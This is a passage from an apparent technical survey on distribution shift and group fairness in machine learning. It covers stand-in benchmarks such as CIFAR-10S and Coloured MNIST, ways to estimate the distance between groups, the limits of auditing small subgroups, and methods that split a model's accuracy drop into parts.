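| Grey, training | 1% | 19% |
| Colour, test | 10% | 10% |
| Grey, test | 10% | 10% |

In the training data, each of the ten classes has shares in the two groups that differ by 18 percentage points. Half the sum of these differences gives a TV of 0.90, so the label overlap is 0.10. In the test data, the overlap is 1. If a share s of each class has its usual colour type, the training overlap is 2(1 − s), so a researcher can set the overlap to any value from 0 to 1 by choosing s.

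The change from training to test is label shift within each colour group, because P(Y | A) changes while the distribution of pictures for a given class and colour type stays the same. If each combination of class and colour type counts as a group, the same change is a group-mix shift over 20 groups.

Wang and colleagues trained a standard neural network on CIFAR-10S and measured 89.0% accuracy on the colour test images. A network trained only on grey images reached 93.0% on the same test. The first network had learned to associate colour with the five classes whose training images were mostly in colour, so it predicted those classes too often when every test image was in colour.

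### Coloured MNIST

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced a coloured version of MNIST in which the artificial attribute predicts the label better than the digit does. The recipe has three steps:

1. Give each image the label 0 if its digit is from 0 to 4, and 1 if it is from 5 to 9.
2. Flip the label of each image with a probability of 25%.
3. Colour images with the label 1 red and those with the label 0 green, but swap the colour with a probability that depends on the dataset.

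There are two training sets and one test set. The table treats the two labels as equally common, which is nearly true of MNIST.

| Dataset | Chance of a swapped colour | Label overlap of red and green | Chance that a red 3 has the label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training set | 20% | 0.40 | 57% |
| Second training set | 10% | 0.20 | 75% |
| Test set | 90% | 0.20 | 4% |

The second training set and the test set have the same label overlap, but the relation between colour and label is reversed. Label overlap, like the distance between the two groups of MNIST writers, has no direction, so it does not reflect the reversal that makes a model fail.

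The last column shows a conditional shift. A red 3 usually has the label 1 in the training sets but almost never does in the test set. A network trained in the ordinary way was 87.4% accurate on the training sets and 17.1% accurate on the test set, far worse than guessing. A network given only grey digits scored 73.0% on the test set, close to the maximum of 75% that the flipped labels allow. The paper's method, which looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in both training sets, scored 66.9%.

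Without the random label flips, the digit would predict the label perfectly and a model would be less likely to use colour. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes another version that links colour to the label by keeping most of the images whose colour matches the label and few of the others. Among images labelled 1, 90%, 80% and 10% have the matching colour in the three datasets, as in the original recipe, but P(Y | X) stays the same, so this is covariate shift. Two papers can therefore use coloured digits with identical colour counts but test different kinds of shift.

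A third version, CI-MNIST, uses odd and even digits on blue or red backgrounds. In one test in *FairIF* (Wang, Wu and He, 2022), 85% of one class and 15% of the other have a blue background, which gives a label overlap of 0.30. The paper also tests unequal group sizes and unequal class sizes, changing one property at a time.

### What an artificial attribute makes possible

Because the researcher creates the link between attribute and label, the cause of a model's errors is known. It can also be corrected exactly. In CIFAR-10S, let d be the colour type. A model that predicts class and colour type together can be adjusted to the test data with this formula:

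P_test(y, d | x) ∝ P_train(y, d | x) · P_test(y, d) / P_train(y, d)

A common combination of class and colour type makes up 9.5% of the training images and a rare one makes up 0.5%, while each makes up 5% of the test images. The correction therefore multiplies the model's probabilities by 0.53 for common combinations and by 10 for rare ones, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, it raised accuracy from 87.3% to 90.3%. The correction requires images of a given class and colour type to look alike in training and test, which the recipe guarantees. A researcher working with photographs of people would have to check this.

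Researchers can also adjust the strength of the link between colour and class. Wang and colleagues varied the proportion of colour images in each class and compared ordinary training with "domain-independent" training, which gives colour and grey images separate output layers in a shared network and adds their scores to get the final answer. Domain-independent training did better at every level they tried, and its advantage grew with the imbalance. In a demographic dataset, researchers can change the imbalance only by discarding data.

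### What it leaves out

Every CIFAR-10S image is either colour or grey, and a simple program can tell which, so the dataset has no equivalent of the FairFace photographs that annotators could reasonably call either Latino or White. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that gender is more fluid and harder to recognise, and that it affects a picture in more complicated ways than removing colour does. A method that needs to know each example's group has much poorer information on faces than on CIFAR-10S, where that information is perfect.

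The colour and grey test sets also contain the same pictures, so only colour can explain a difference in results between them. Groups of people, by contrast, differ in many ways at once. In FairFace, race is linked to the country where a photograph came from, and nobody has listed everything else that varies with race. A method that removes the effect of the recorded attribute can therefore still leave the effect of an unrecorded one.

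CIFAR-10S also removes the conflict between fairness and accuracy. A perfect classifier satisfies demographic parity on CIFAR-10S, because the label overlap in the test data is 1, but violates it on Adult, where base rates differ by sex. Success on CIFAR-10S is therefore no evidence that a method can achieve parity on data like Adult's with little loss of accuracy.

Finally, mistaking a grey frog for a deer harms nobody, so the benchmark can't help anyone decide which errors matter most or whether to build the classifier. *Test-Time Collective Action* acknowledges this limit even for its FairFace results. Closing an accuracy gap in a gender classifier does not answer critics who consider the task itself harmful to transgender and non-binary people.

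### Whether rankings carry over

Researchers often use a stand-in dataset to choose between methods, which works only if the best methods on stand-in groups are also among the best on demographic groups. Wang and colleagues tested the same methods on CIFAR-10S and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. The CelebA task was to recognise attributes such as smiling, and the groups were men and women. The CelebA score is mean average precision, weighted so that men and women count equally.

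| Training method | CIFAR-10S accuracy | CelebA score |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-independent training | 92.0% | 76.3% |
| Showing rare combinations more often | 89.1% | 77.6% |
| Ordinary training | 88.5% | 74.7% |
| Predicting label and group together, uncorrected | 87.3% | 73.8% |
| Adversarial training, which hides the group from the model | 83.8% | 71.9% |

The methods rank in the same order, except that the top two swap places. The relation between imbalance and benefit also carried over to CelebA, where domain-independent training helped most with attributes heavily concentrated in one gender. It always helped when at least 80% of an attribute's positive examples came from one gender.

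Whether showing rare combinations more often helped depended on the stand-in. When Wang and colleagues replaced the grey images with pictures from the ImageNet collection, this method scored 78.6%, compared with 79.4% for ordinary training, because the network had memorised the few rare pictures it saw repeatedly. The researchers expect the method to work best when the groups look similar, the imbalance is mild and the dataset is large, as in CelebA.

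*A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is a broader comparison of 13 methods. It uses CIFAR-10S, CelebA with gender as the attribute, and the face dataset UTKFace with either age or race as the attribute. One of its measures is the gap between groups in true positive rate or in false positive rate, whichever is larger. The results for this measure give the following rank correlations, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

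| Comparison | All 13 methods | Without the three weakest |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10S and CelebA | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10S and UTKFace by race | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10S and UTKFace by age | 0.33 | −0.32 |
| CelebA and UTKFace by race | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| CelebA and UTKFace by age | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| UTKFace by race and by age | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Across all 13 methods, results on CIFAR-10S agree moderately well with those on the face data, and only slightly less than the face data agree among themselves. Much of the agreement comes from three methods that finish in the bottom four everywhere: adversarial training and two versions of a method that adds a fixed pattern to each image. Without them, the correlations are weak or negative. The remaining ten methods are too few for precise estimates, but the pattern suggests CIFAR-10S is more useful for rejecting poor methods than for choosing the best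 one.

Domain-independent training is an example of how wrong such a choice could be. It had the smallest gap of all 13 methods on CIFAR-10S, at 1 percentage point, and on UTKFace by race, at 1.6 points. On UTKFace by age, it came eleventh with a gap of 81 points, while discarding examples from the larger groups gave a gap of 26 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that results from one dataset are hard to generalise to others. Their two UTKFace tests both predict gender from the same kind of photographs, so a ranking may not transfer even between tests on real faces.

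The choice of neural network can matter as much as the choice of dataset. Wang, Wu and He ranked ordinary training and five fairness methods by the accuracy gap between groups. The ranking was the same on FairFace and CelebA. The rank correlation between FairFace and CI-MNIST with an overlap of 0.30 was 0.09, 0.31 or 0.71, depending on which of three networks they used for the digits. One method, CFair, had the smallest gap with the first network and the largest with the second. Nearly all the gaps on the digits were below one percentage point, compared with 4 to 7 points on FairFace, so small random differences could easily change the ranking.

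Shekhar and colleagues tested a procedure that collects more data from the group with the highest error. It beat equal sampling throughout training on the Fashion-MNIST stand-in pairs, and was also clearly better on UTKFace with ethnicity as the attribute. On Adult, with four groups by race and sex, it helped only while the training set was small. With more data, both approaches reached about 80.5% accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy, white men, who already make up 63% of the rows. This is roughly the best that logistic regression can do for white men even when fitted to them alone, so extra examples had little effect.

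## Measuring how far apart two groups are

CIFAR-10S was built with a chosen overlap between its colour and grey images, so that overlap is known. For groups of people, researchers have to estimate overlap from a sample. They can estimate label overlap from counts alone, but feature overlap takes more work.

### Label overlap from counts

A researcher can estimate the label overlap of two groups as follows:

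1. Calculate the share of each target label in each group, and from these shares the total variation distance (TV) and the label overlap.
2. Draw a new sample from each group, as large as the original and with replacement, so that some examples appear several times and others not at all. Recalculate the TV.
3. Repeat the resampling a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form a bootstrap interval.

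Adult has many men and many women, so the interval around the TV of 0.195 between them is narrow, at about 0.188 to 0.201.

Sociologists use the same formula to measure residential segregation, with neighbourhoods in place of labels. *The Divergence Index* (2015) describes the result as the share of one group that would have to move to make the two distributions equal.

### Why small samples exaggerate TV

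The plain estimate of TV tends to be too high when a group has few examples per label. Chance makes the measured shares differ even if the true shares are equal. The formula counts every difference as positive, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. If two groups have the same label distribution and n examples each, the estimate averages about

Σ √( P(y) · (1 − P(y)) / (π·n) ), with the sum over all labels y

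With nine equally common labels and 100 examples per group, the expected TV estimate is 0.16, although the true TV is zero. With 10,000 examples per group, the expected estimate is 0.016.

The measured total variation (TV) distance between Adult's two smallest race categories is 0.006. Even if their base rates were identical, sampling variation would produce an average TV of about 0.019, roughly three times the measured value.

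The bootstrap does not remove this bias, because resampling adds a second round of chance differences. In the example with nine labels and 100 examples per group, the resampled TV would average about 0.23, compared with 0.16 for the original estimate. A common correction subtracts this difference from the original estimate. That lowers it to about 0.09, which is still too high.

A permutation test is better for deciding whether the groups differ at all. The researcher pools the two groups, shuffles the group labels many times and recalculates the TV after each shuffle. If the real TV is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. Merging rare labels also reduces the bias, but it hides any difference between the merged labels.

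### Comparing inputs with a classifier

To measure how far apart two groups' inputs are, a researcher can train a classifier to predict the group from the input. The better the classifier does on new examples, the further apart the groups must be. Counting identical inputs does not work because almost every photograph is unique, so the TV would be 1 even between two random halves of the same group.

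The right score for the classifier is balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two groups. Ordinary accuracy depends on group size. A classifier that answers "man" for every row in Adult is right 67% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

Let S be the set of inputs for which the classifier answers "group a". It is right about group a with probability P(S | a) and right about group b with probability 1 − P(S | b), so

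balanced accuracy = ½ · [P(S | a) + 1 − P(S | b)] = ½ + ½ · [P(S | a) − P(S | b)]

The last bracket is the gap between the two groups' probabilities for one event, S, and TV is the largest such gap, so the bracket cannot exceed the TV. The best possible balanced accuracy is therefore (1 + TV)/2, the same limit as for guessing a pupil's school from how the pupil travels. A classifier reaches it if S contains exactly the inputs that are more common in group a. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, state the same relation in terms of error, whose minimum is ½ − TV/2. Rearranging gives a lower bound from any classifier:

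TV ≥ 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

A balanced accuracy of 80% implies a TV of at least 0.60 and a feature overlap of at most 0.40. The bound still holds if the classifier is poor, but it is weaker. At 50% accuracy, the lower bound on TV is zero, so the two groups could be any distance apart.

The bound applies to the classifier's true balanced accuracy, which a test set only estimates. If a classifier scores 80% on 500 new examples from each group, the 95% interval is about 77.5% to 82.5%, and its lower end gives a bound on TV of 0.55. With 22 examples from each group, the bound would be only about 0.36. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) develops bounds of this kind, which exceed the true TV only with a small probability that the user chooses. A researcher who tries many classifiers should choose one on separate data, because picking the one with the best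 test score makes the bound too high.

Tao and colleagues tested the approach on simulated normal distributions with 2 to 12 variables. The average error of the estimated TV stayed at 0.002 or 0.003. A method that first estimates each distribution by smoothing had an average error of 0.008 with two variables and 0.115 with eight. However, the researchers gave their classifier the correct mathematical form for normal distributions, and the correct form is not known for real data.

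### The husband-and-wife trap in Adult

A group classifier can succeed for an uninteresting reason. In Adult, the "relationship" column reveals the sex of husbands and wives. The rule "man if the value is 'Husband', otherwise woman" is right for nearly all women and for the roughly 60% of men in the file who are husbands. This column alone therefore gives a balanced accuracy of about 80%, which means the TV is at least 0.60. This does not show that men and women differ in education, occupation or working hours.

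Merging "husband" and "wife" into one value, as ACSIncome does, stops the column from directly revealing a person's sex. Occupation may still reveal it, but that reflects a difference in the work people do and belongs in the measurement. The original column also belongs there when measuring what an income model can learn about sex from its inputs. Running the group classifier with and without the original column shows how much of the distance comes from it.

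Images can contain similar giveaways. A classifier that distinguishes MNIST digits written by students from those written by Census workers may be detecting traces of NIST's two segmentation programs instead of differences in handwriting.

### Comparing inputs within each target label

Two groups can have different inputs simply because they have different proportions of each label. In Adult, for example, high earners tend to have more education, so a group with a larger share of high earners will have more education on average. To separate this effect from other differences, a researcher can train one classifier to predict group membership among people earning above $50,000 and another among the rest. For MNIST, this means training ten classifiers, one per digit.

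If no classifier does better than 50% at telling the groups apart within any label, the groups may differ only by label shift, though a stronger classifier might still separate them. If the groups have the same label proportions but the classifiers can separate them within labels, the difference is a presentation shift, as Grother's results suggest for the two groups of writers.

Researchers can also calculate the overlap of the full data, which is 1 minus the TV between P(X, Y | A=a) and P(X, Y | A=b). The full-data overlap is never larger than the label overlap. Any event that concerns only the label, such as "income above $50,000", is also an event in the full data. Including the inputs adds more events, so the TV, which is the largest gap in probability between the groups, can only stay the same or grow. For men and women in Adult, the label overlap is 0.805, so the full-data overlap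 is at most 0.805.

Feature overlap is an upper limit on full-data overlap for the same reason. With the original "relationship" column, feature overlap is at most about 0.40, so full-data overlap is too. Under strict label shift, both groups have the same distribution of inputs within each label, so full-data overlap equals label overlap. A researcher can bound full-data overlap directly by giving the group classifier the target label as an extra input.

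### Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy

Total variation (TV) distance does not depend on how far apart two values are. If everyone in one group is 30 and everyone in the other is 31, the TV distance between their age distributions is 1. It would still be 1 if everyone in the second group were 70.

Wasserstein distance takes this into account. It is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if they were piles of earth, where work is the amount moved times the distance. It is 1 year in the first age example and 40 years in the second. A variant called Wasserstein-2 averages the squared distances and takes the square root, so long moves count for more.

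Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares examples in pairs. The user chooses a similarity function k, which is high for two examples that are alike. Then

MMD² = average k within group a + average k within group b − 2 × average k between the groups

If the groups have the same distribution, two examples from different groups are as similar on average as two from the same group, and the MMD is zero. With a suitable k, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are the same.

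| Measure | When to prefer it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| TV | Labels have no order, or the aim is to bound overlap | Ignores how far apart values are |
| Wasserstein distance | A few numerical features with meaningful units, such as age or weekly hours | Depends on how the features are scaled, and needs very large samples when there are many features |
| MMD | Many features, and the question is whether the groups differ at all | Has no natural unit and depends on k |

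The scaling problem is serious for tables like Adult. If age is in years and sex is coded as 0 or 1, a difference in sex adds no more to the distance between two people than a one-year difference in age. Dividing each column by its standard deviation is a common remedy, but it is still a choice about how much weight to give each column.

### How the representation changes image results

Raw pixels are a poor basis for measuring the distance between images, because shifting a digit slightly changes many pixels even though the digit still looks the same to a person. Researchers therefore often convert each image into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare the embeddings.

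Tao and colleagues compared real MNIST digits with digits from a generative model at three stages of its training. They used embeddings from ResNet-18, a standard neural network, and from a random projection, which combines the pixels with random weights. The table gives their classifier's estimates of the TV.

| Embedding | After 100 passes through the data | After 300 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
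| ResNet-18, 20 numbers | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-18, 50 numbers | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Random projection, 35 numbers | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

For the same images, the total variation (TV) distance between the two groups is 0.34 or 0.88, depending on the embedding. Both figures can be correct because embeddings can discard different amounts of the difference between the groups. No embedding can add to that difference, so the true TV of the embeddings is never higher than that of the images. If the estimates are accurate, the TV of the images is at least 0.88, and ResNet-18, which gave the lower figure, discarded much of the difference.

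The comparison is more reliable within a row. With every embedding, the generated digits were closest to the real ones after 500 passes and furthest after 100. The improvement from 300 to 500 passes is much smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so it is weak evidence that the extra passes helped.

An embedding from a network trained to recognise race will probably put FairFace's race groups further apart than one from a network trained to recognise smiles. A distance between two groups of images therefore means little without the name of the embedding.

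### When an overall distance hides a group

Even a suitable distance can mislead if a researcher calculates it only for the whole population. *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift* (Stein, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a subset of Adult, where the aim is to explain how the low-income population differs from the high-income population.

One way to explain the difference between the two income groups is to list changes that would make the low-income group resemble the high-income one. An existing method sorts low-income people into clusters and applies one set of changes, such as more education or a higher age, to each cluster. Its score is the percentage by which the changes reduce the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the two groups.

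The method removed 87% of the distance overall but only 73.6% among women. One of its changes turned a mostly male cluster into a mostly female one, and it changed the recorded sex of 24.5% of the low-income people in total. A policymaker who wants to raise incomes can't use an explanation that relies on changing people's sex.

Stein and colleagues then chose the changes to give the best result for whichever sex had the lower score. This removed 81.8% of the distance among women and 86.6% overall, which was 8.2 percentage points more for women and 0.4 points less overall than before.

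### How little a small group can show

The smallest cell in FairFace's training set has 22 examples. If a model is right on 21 examples from a group of that size, its measured accuracy is 95.5%, and the exact 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 77% to 99.9%.

This Clopper-Pearson interval comes directly from the binomial distribution. At a true accuracy of 77.2%, the chance of 21 or more correct answers out of 22 is 2.5%, which gives the lower limit. At 99.9%, the chance of 21 or fewer is about 2.5%, which gives the upper limit. The usual shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 87% to 104%, but accuracy can't exceed 100%, and the lower limit is too high.

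Fairness rules that ignore group size can also be unreliable. Many audits flag a group if its rate of positive predictions differs from everyone else's by more than a fixed amount, such as ten percentage points. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) compared this rule with confidence intervals on 20 random splits of Adult. The fixed rule flagged a small group whose gap could easily be due to chance. It also missed a large group whose gap was below ten points but too consistent to be due to chance.

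Their alternative depends on the counts of positive and negative predictions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, a standard large-sample test is accurate enough. Otherwise, they simulate many pairs of true rates that are plausible given the counts, and flag the group if the middle 95% of the simulated gaps excludes zero.

Some groups are too small for any result to show a significant disadvantage. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that when a model gives 90% of people a negative prediction, a group needs at least 35 members, all with negative predictions, to show such a disadvantage. If the group were treated like everyone else, the chance that all 35 would get negative predictions would be 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, uses the term "resolution limit" of fairness for the smallest gap that a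 group of a given size can reveal.

### Testing many groups at once

If a model treated all 126 FairFace cells alike, testing each cell at the usual 5% level would still produce about six false alarms on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests, so a cell needs a p-value below 0.0004 to be flagged. This makes any false alarm unlikely but misses many real gaps.

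The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value in position k with k × 5% / m.
3. Find the last position at which the p-value is at or below this limit, and flag every group up to it.

With 126 cells, the limit is 0.0004 for the smallest p-value and 0.004 for the tenth. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or dependent in certain ways, but it also requires accurate p-values. In simulations, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) combined the procedure with four tests, and two of the tests still produced far more false flags than intended at the study's group sizes.

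Chance also distorts summaries across groups. Suppose that a model is 90% accurate for each of ten groups, with 100 test examples per group. The measured accuracies will vary by about three percentage points, and the best and worst groups will typically be about nine points apart. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common summaries of such gaps exaggerate the true differences. For the variance across K groups, *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) gives a correction:

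corrected variance = max(0, measured variance − (1/K) Σ σₖ²)

where σₖ is the standard error of group k's result. Without a correction, comparisons between groupings are unfair. A model will usually look more unequal across FairFace's 126 cells than across its seven race groups, partly because the cells are smaller.

A model may perform worse for an intersectional group only because the effects of separate attributes add up. Suppose its accuracy is 5 points lower for women and 10 points lower for people over 70. If it is 15 points lower for women over 70, the model serves them badly, but the two separate effects fully account for the gap. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a study of language-model audits, tested whether methods can recognise such cases. It built 150 datasets with 738 subgroups each, in which attributes had separate effects but no additional effect in combination.

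A baseline built on single attributes flagged an average of 66.1 subgroups per dataset as intersectional, all wrongly. The paper's method, which compares each subgroup with the sum of its attributes' separate effects, flagged an average of 0.09 per dataset. On 13 real models, the baseline flagged about 52 subgroups per model, and the paper's method also flagged only about nine of those.

### What subgroup audits can detect

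A test may find no gap between two groups because it had little chance of detecting one. A test's power is its probability of detecting a real gap. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) measured power in simulated data where some groups had a true positive rate 15 percentage points below that of a large reference group.

| Positive examples in the group | Share of runs that detected the 15-point gap |
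|---|---|
| 5 | 9% |
| 30 | 52% |
| 120 | 95% |

In the same simulated setting, the test also flagged about 7% of groups with no gap, so with five positive examples it hardly distinguished a large gap from none.

The same paper divided Adult by race, sex, age and US or foreign origin, separately and in every combination. The training set contained a tenth of the rows, with an average of 4.9 high earners per subgroup. On the test set, which was nine times as large, an audit of about 221 subgroups found significant gaps in about 61 after the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The subgroups overlap, so these are not 61 separate findings. For example, a gap for Black women also affects the results for women and for Black people.

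Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, studied the same problem with simulated patients, 16 disease-prediction tasks and 15 attributes such as age, income and insurance. Their gap is the larger of the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate. They compare it with a minimum detectable effect, roughly the smallest gap that a test would detect 80% of the time:

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

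Here n is the number of positive examples in the smallest group, and p is a reference rate, which they set at 30%.

The average gap for age was 0.11 and was not significant in any task. But the smallest age group had only about 30 positive examples, so the minimum detectable effect was 0.33 and the audit could not have ruled out a problem with age. The gap was larger for race (0.27) than for food security (0.19), but it was significant in only 11 of the 16 tasks for race and in all 16 for food security. The smallest race group had about nine positive examples, compared with 123 in the smallest food security group.

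The formula is a rough guide. It assumes that the comparison group is as small as the smallest group, so it can overstate the minimum detectable effect when the comparison group is much larger. The gap for housing was significant in every task, even though it was 0.17 and the minimum detectable effect was 0.21.

The choice of test affects power as well. In simulations with 100 to 1,000 examples, *FairTree* (2026) compared two tests for systematic differences in a model's errors, a permutation test and a fluctuation test. When the differences were moderate, the fluctuation test detected a meaningful share of them, while the permutation test detected almost none. With 500 examples, the fluctuation test also kept high power when the minority group made up only 20% of the sample.

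Low statistical power matters most when an audit certifies a model as fair. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) bases certification on whether the confidence intervals for the groups' gaps contain zero. The interval for a very small group is usually wide enough to contain zero, so a model can pass because there is too little data. FairFace's smallest cell, for example, probably has about three images in the validation set.

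*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating such groups as unresolved. Researchers can collect more data or merge similar groups, although merging may hide the gap they are looking for. If they suspect harm to a group that remains too small, the paper advises examining how the system makes decisions, which features it uses and how those features relate to the protected attribute.

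## Finding out why a model does worse on one group

Explaining why a model is less accurate on one group requires looking at its errors as well as the distance between the groups' data. A large distance doesn't always cause more errors. For example, a model can classify two hospitals' X-rays equally well if they differ only in the name printed in the corner. A model can also make many errors when the distance is small, as when one trained on one group of employees mispredicts the pay of another group with the same qualifications.

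### Relative regret

A model may do worse on a group because the group is hard for any model to predict, or because this particular model suits it badly. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two by comparing a model trained on group P with the best model for group Q:

relative regret = (error on Q of the model trained on P) / (error on Q of the best model for Q) − 1

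If the model trained on P misclassifies 12% of Q and the best model for Q misclassifies 10%, the relative regret is 20%. A value of zero means that training on Q would not have helped.

Liu and colleagues used XGBoost, a popular gradient boosted decision tree model, to calculate relative regret for five tables that researchers often use to compare demographic groups. P was the largest group in each table and Q was the smallest. In Adult, P was white men and Q was non-white women. Relative regret was small in all five tables, which suggested to the researchers that P(Y | X) is largely the same across these groups.

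For Adult, this conclusion goes further than the evidence. Error counts show only whether a model's probability is on the correct side of 50%. If 40% of white men and 10% of non-white women with the same schooling and occupation earn more than $50,000, a model trained on white men would predict "below" for these women, and so would the best model for them. The relative regret would be zero, although the probabilities differ by a factor of four. This can easily happen in a group with few high earners, because most of its members have a probability below 50% under either model.

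Log loss would show the difference. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, averaged over all examples. For the women in this example, a model that predicts 40% has a log loss of 0.551, and one that predicts the correct 10% has a log loss of 0.325. The relative regret in log loss is about 70%.

A calibration check would also reveal it. A model is calibrated for a group if, among members given a 40% chance of having the positive label, about 40% have it. Here only 10% do. The error matters if someone uses the probabilities directly, for example to rank applicants.

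Relative regret can also be too low because the best model for Q is an estimate. Non-white women are the smallest of the four groups in Adult, so a model trained on them alone may have a much higher error than the best possible model. That extra error lowers the measured regret of the model trained on white men.

Pfohl and colleagues provide a partial test with log loss, using Californian survey data and groups defined by race and ethnicity. On ACSIncome, including each person's group as an input improved predictions only slightly, and differences in the other inputs explained much of the variation in performance, which supports Liu and colleagues' reading for income. On ACSPublicCoverage, where the model predicts whether a person on a low income has public health insurance, including the group improved predictions for nearly every group, and differences in the other inputs generally did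 not explain the gaps.

Liu and colleagues had also found small relative regret on the public coverage task. The two studies define groups differently, so their results do not directly contradict each other. But one would expect this contrast if error counts hide real differences in P(Y | X).

### Splitting an accuracy drop into parts

Relative regret shows whether a better model exists for a group but not why the current one fails. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) addresses the second question by splitting the difference in error between two populations into a part due to differences in the covariates and a part due to differences in how the outcome depends on them.

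The difficulty is that P(Y | X) can be compared only for inputs that occur in both populations. If P contains nobody over 60, its data cannot show whether 65-year-olds in P would have had the same incomes as those in Q. The method therefore constructs a shared distribution, S, which gives weight only to inputs found in both:

1. Train a model on P and measure its errors on new examples from P and from Q.
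2. Train a second classifier to tell from the input alone which population an example came from. Let π(x) be its probability that input x came from Q, with equally many examples from each population.
3. Weight each example from P by π(x) and each example from Q by 1 − π(x). Both weighted samples then have the same distribution of inputs, S. An example that could only have come from one population gets almost no weight.
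4. Calculate the model's average error in each weighted sample.

If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of the inputs in the two populations, the density of S is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's error rates for input x in P and in Q, and let E_P, E_Q and E_S be averages over the inputs in P, Q and S. Then

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

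The middle bracket is the conditional part, because it compares errors on the same inputs in two populations. The other two brackets are the covariate part. The left one measures how much harder the shared inputs are than those in P, and the right one measures how much harder the inputs in Q are than the shared ones.

For example, suppose that a company trains a spam filter on office email (P) and then uses it on private email (Q).

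| Emails | Share of P | Share of Q | Share of S | Error in P | Error in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 15% |
| Long | 20% | 80% | 50% | 30% | 35% |

The filter's overall error is 14% on office email and 31% on private email, a rise of 17 points. Over S, its error is 20% for office email and 25% for private email. The three brackets are therefore 20 − 14 = 6, 25 − 20 = 5 and 31 − 25 = 6 points. The conditional part accounts for 5 of the 17 points, or 29%, and the greater share of long emails accounts for the other 12.

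In his slides *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong explains why the two covariate brackets are worth separating. When he trained an employment classifier only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population, the drop in performance came from inputs that P lacked, such as older people, so the remedy is to collect and label such examples. When the training data included older people but overrepresented young ones, a substantial part of the drop came from the left bracket, so giving more weight to the older people already in the data could help.

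The decomposition has some limits when the populations are demographic groups. In Adult, a comparison of men and women over S would give husbands almost no weight, because the "relationship" column identifies them as men, so the result would mainly describe unmarried people.

The conditional part can also include the effects of label shift, which usually changes P(Y | X). A conditional shift can also lower the error. In the 40% and 10% example, answering "below" is wrong for 40% of the white men and only 10% of the non-white women. The conditional part for these inputs is −30 points, even though the model's probabilities are wrong for the women.

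### From California to Puerto Rico

Liu and colleagues used the decomposition to build WhyShift, a benchmark of tabular datasets in which they identify the type of shift. In one case, they trained XGBoost on data from 20,000 Californians in ACSIncome and tested it on people in Puerto Rico. Accuracy fell from 81.4% to 71.8% in their chart, a difference of 9.6 points, but they report a drop of 10.3 points in the caption. The conditional part accounted for 89% of the drop, or about 9 points.

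To find where the two places differed, the researchers trained an income model on each place's data, using the weights for S, and fitted a small decision tree to the differences between the models' predictions. The predictions differed most for college-educated women aged 31 or over who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education.

Many of these jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish. Liu and colleagues therefore added a feature from the census survey that ACSIncome leaves out, each person's ability to speak English. With this feature, accuracy was 81.5% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico. They report that the drop shrank to 2.1 points, though these accuracies differ by only 1.8. They concluded that the missing feature may be one cause of the conditional shift. Adding it made no significant difference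 when they tested the Californian models in South Dakota.

The improvement is large, but it does not show that the model works well for Puerto Rico. In Liu and colleagues' data, 89.4% of people there have incomes at or below the $50,000 threshold, compared with 58.9% in California. If the test sample had the same proportions, always predicting an income at or below the threshold would be almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the improved model. The best model would then err on at most 10.6% of people, so the relative regret would be at least 166% before the change and at least 91% after it.

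The difference in base rates suggests another explanation for the gain. If Californians who speak little English tend to have low incomes, a model with the new feature will predict incomes below the threshold more often in Puerto Rico. Because nearly nine in ten people there are below the threshold, this raises accuracy whether or not language affects their pay. Comparing log loss, or the true positive rate, before and after adding the feature would help separate the two explanations.

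Liu and colleagues also tried adding labelled examples from Puerto Rico to the training data. For five types of model, 250 examples from the region of the data where the two income models disagreed most raised accuracy more than 250 examples chosen at random. Finding that region requires some labelled data from the new population. They also warn that singling out people for data collection can raise privacy concerns, particularly for marginalised groups.

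### From younger to older workers

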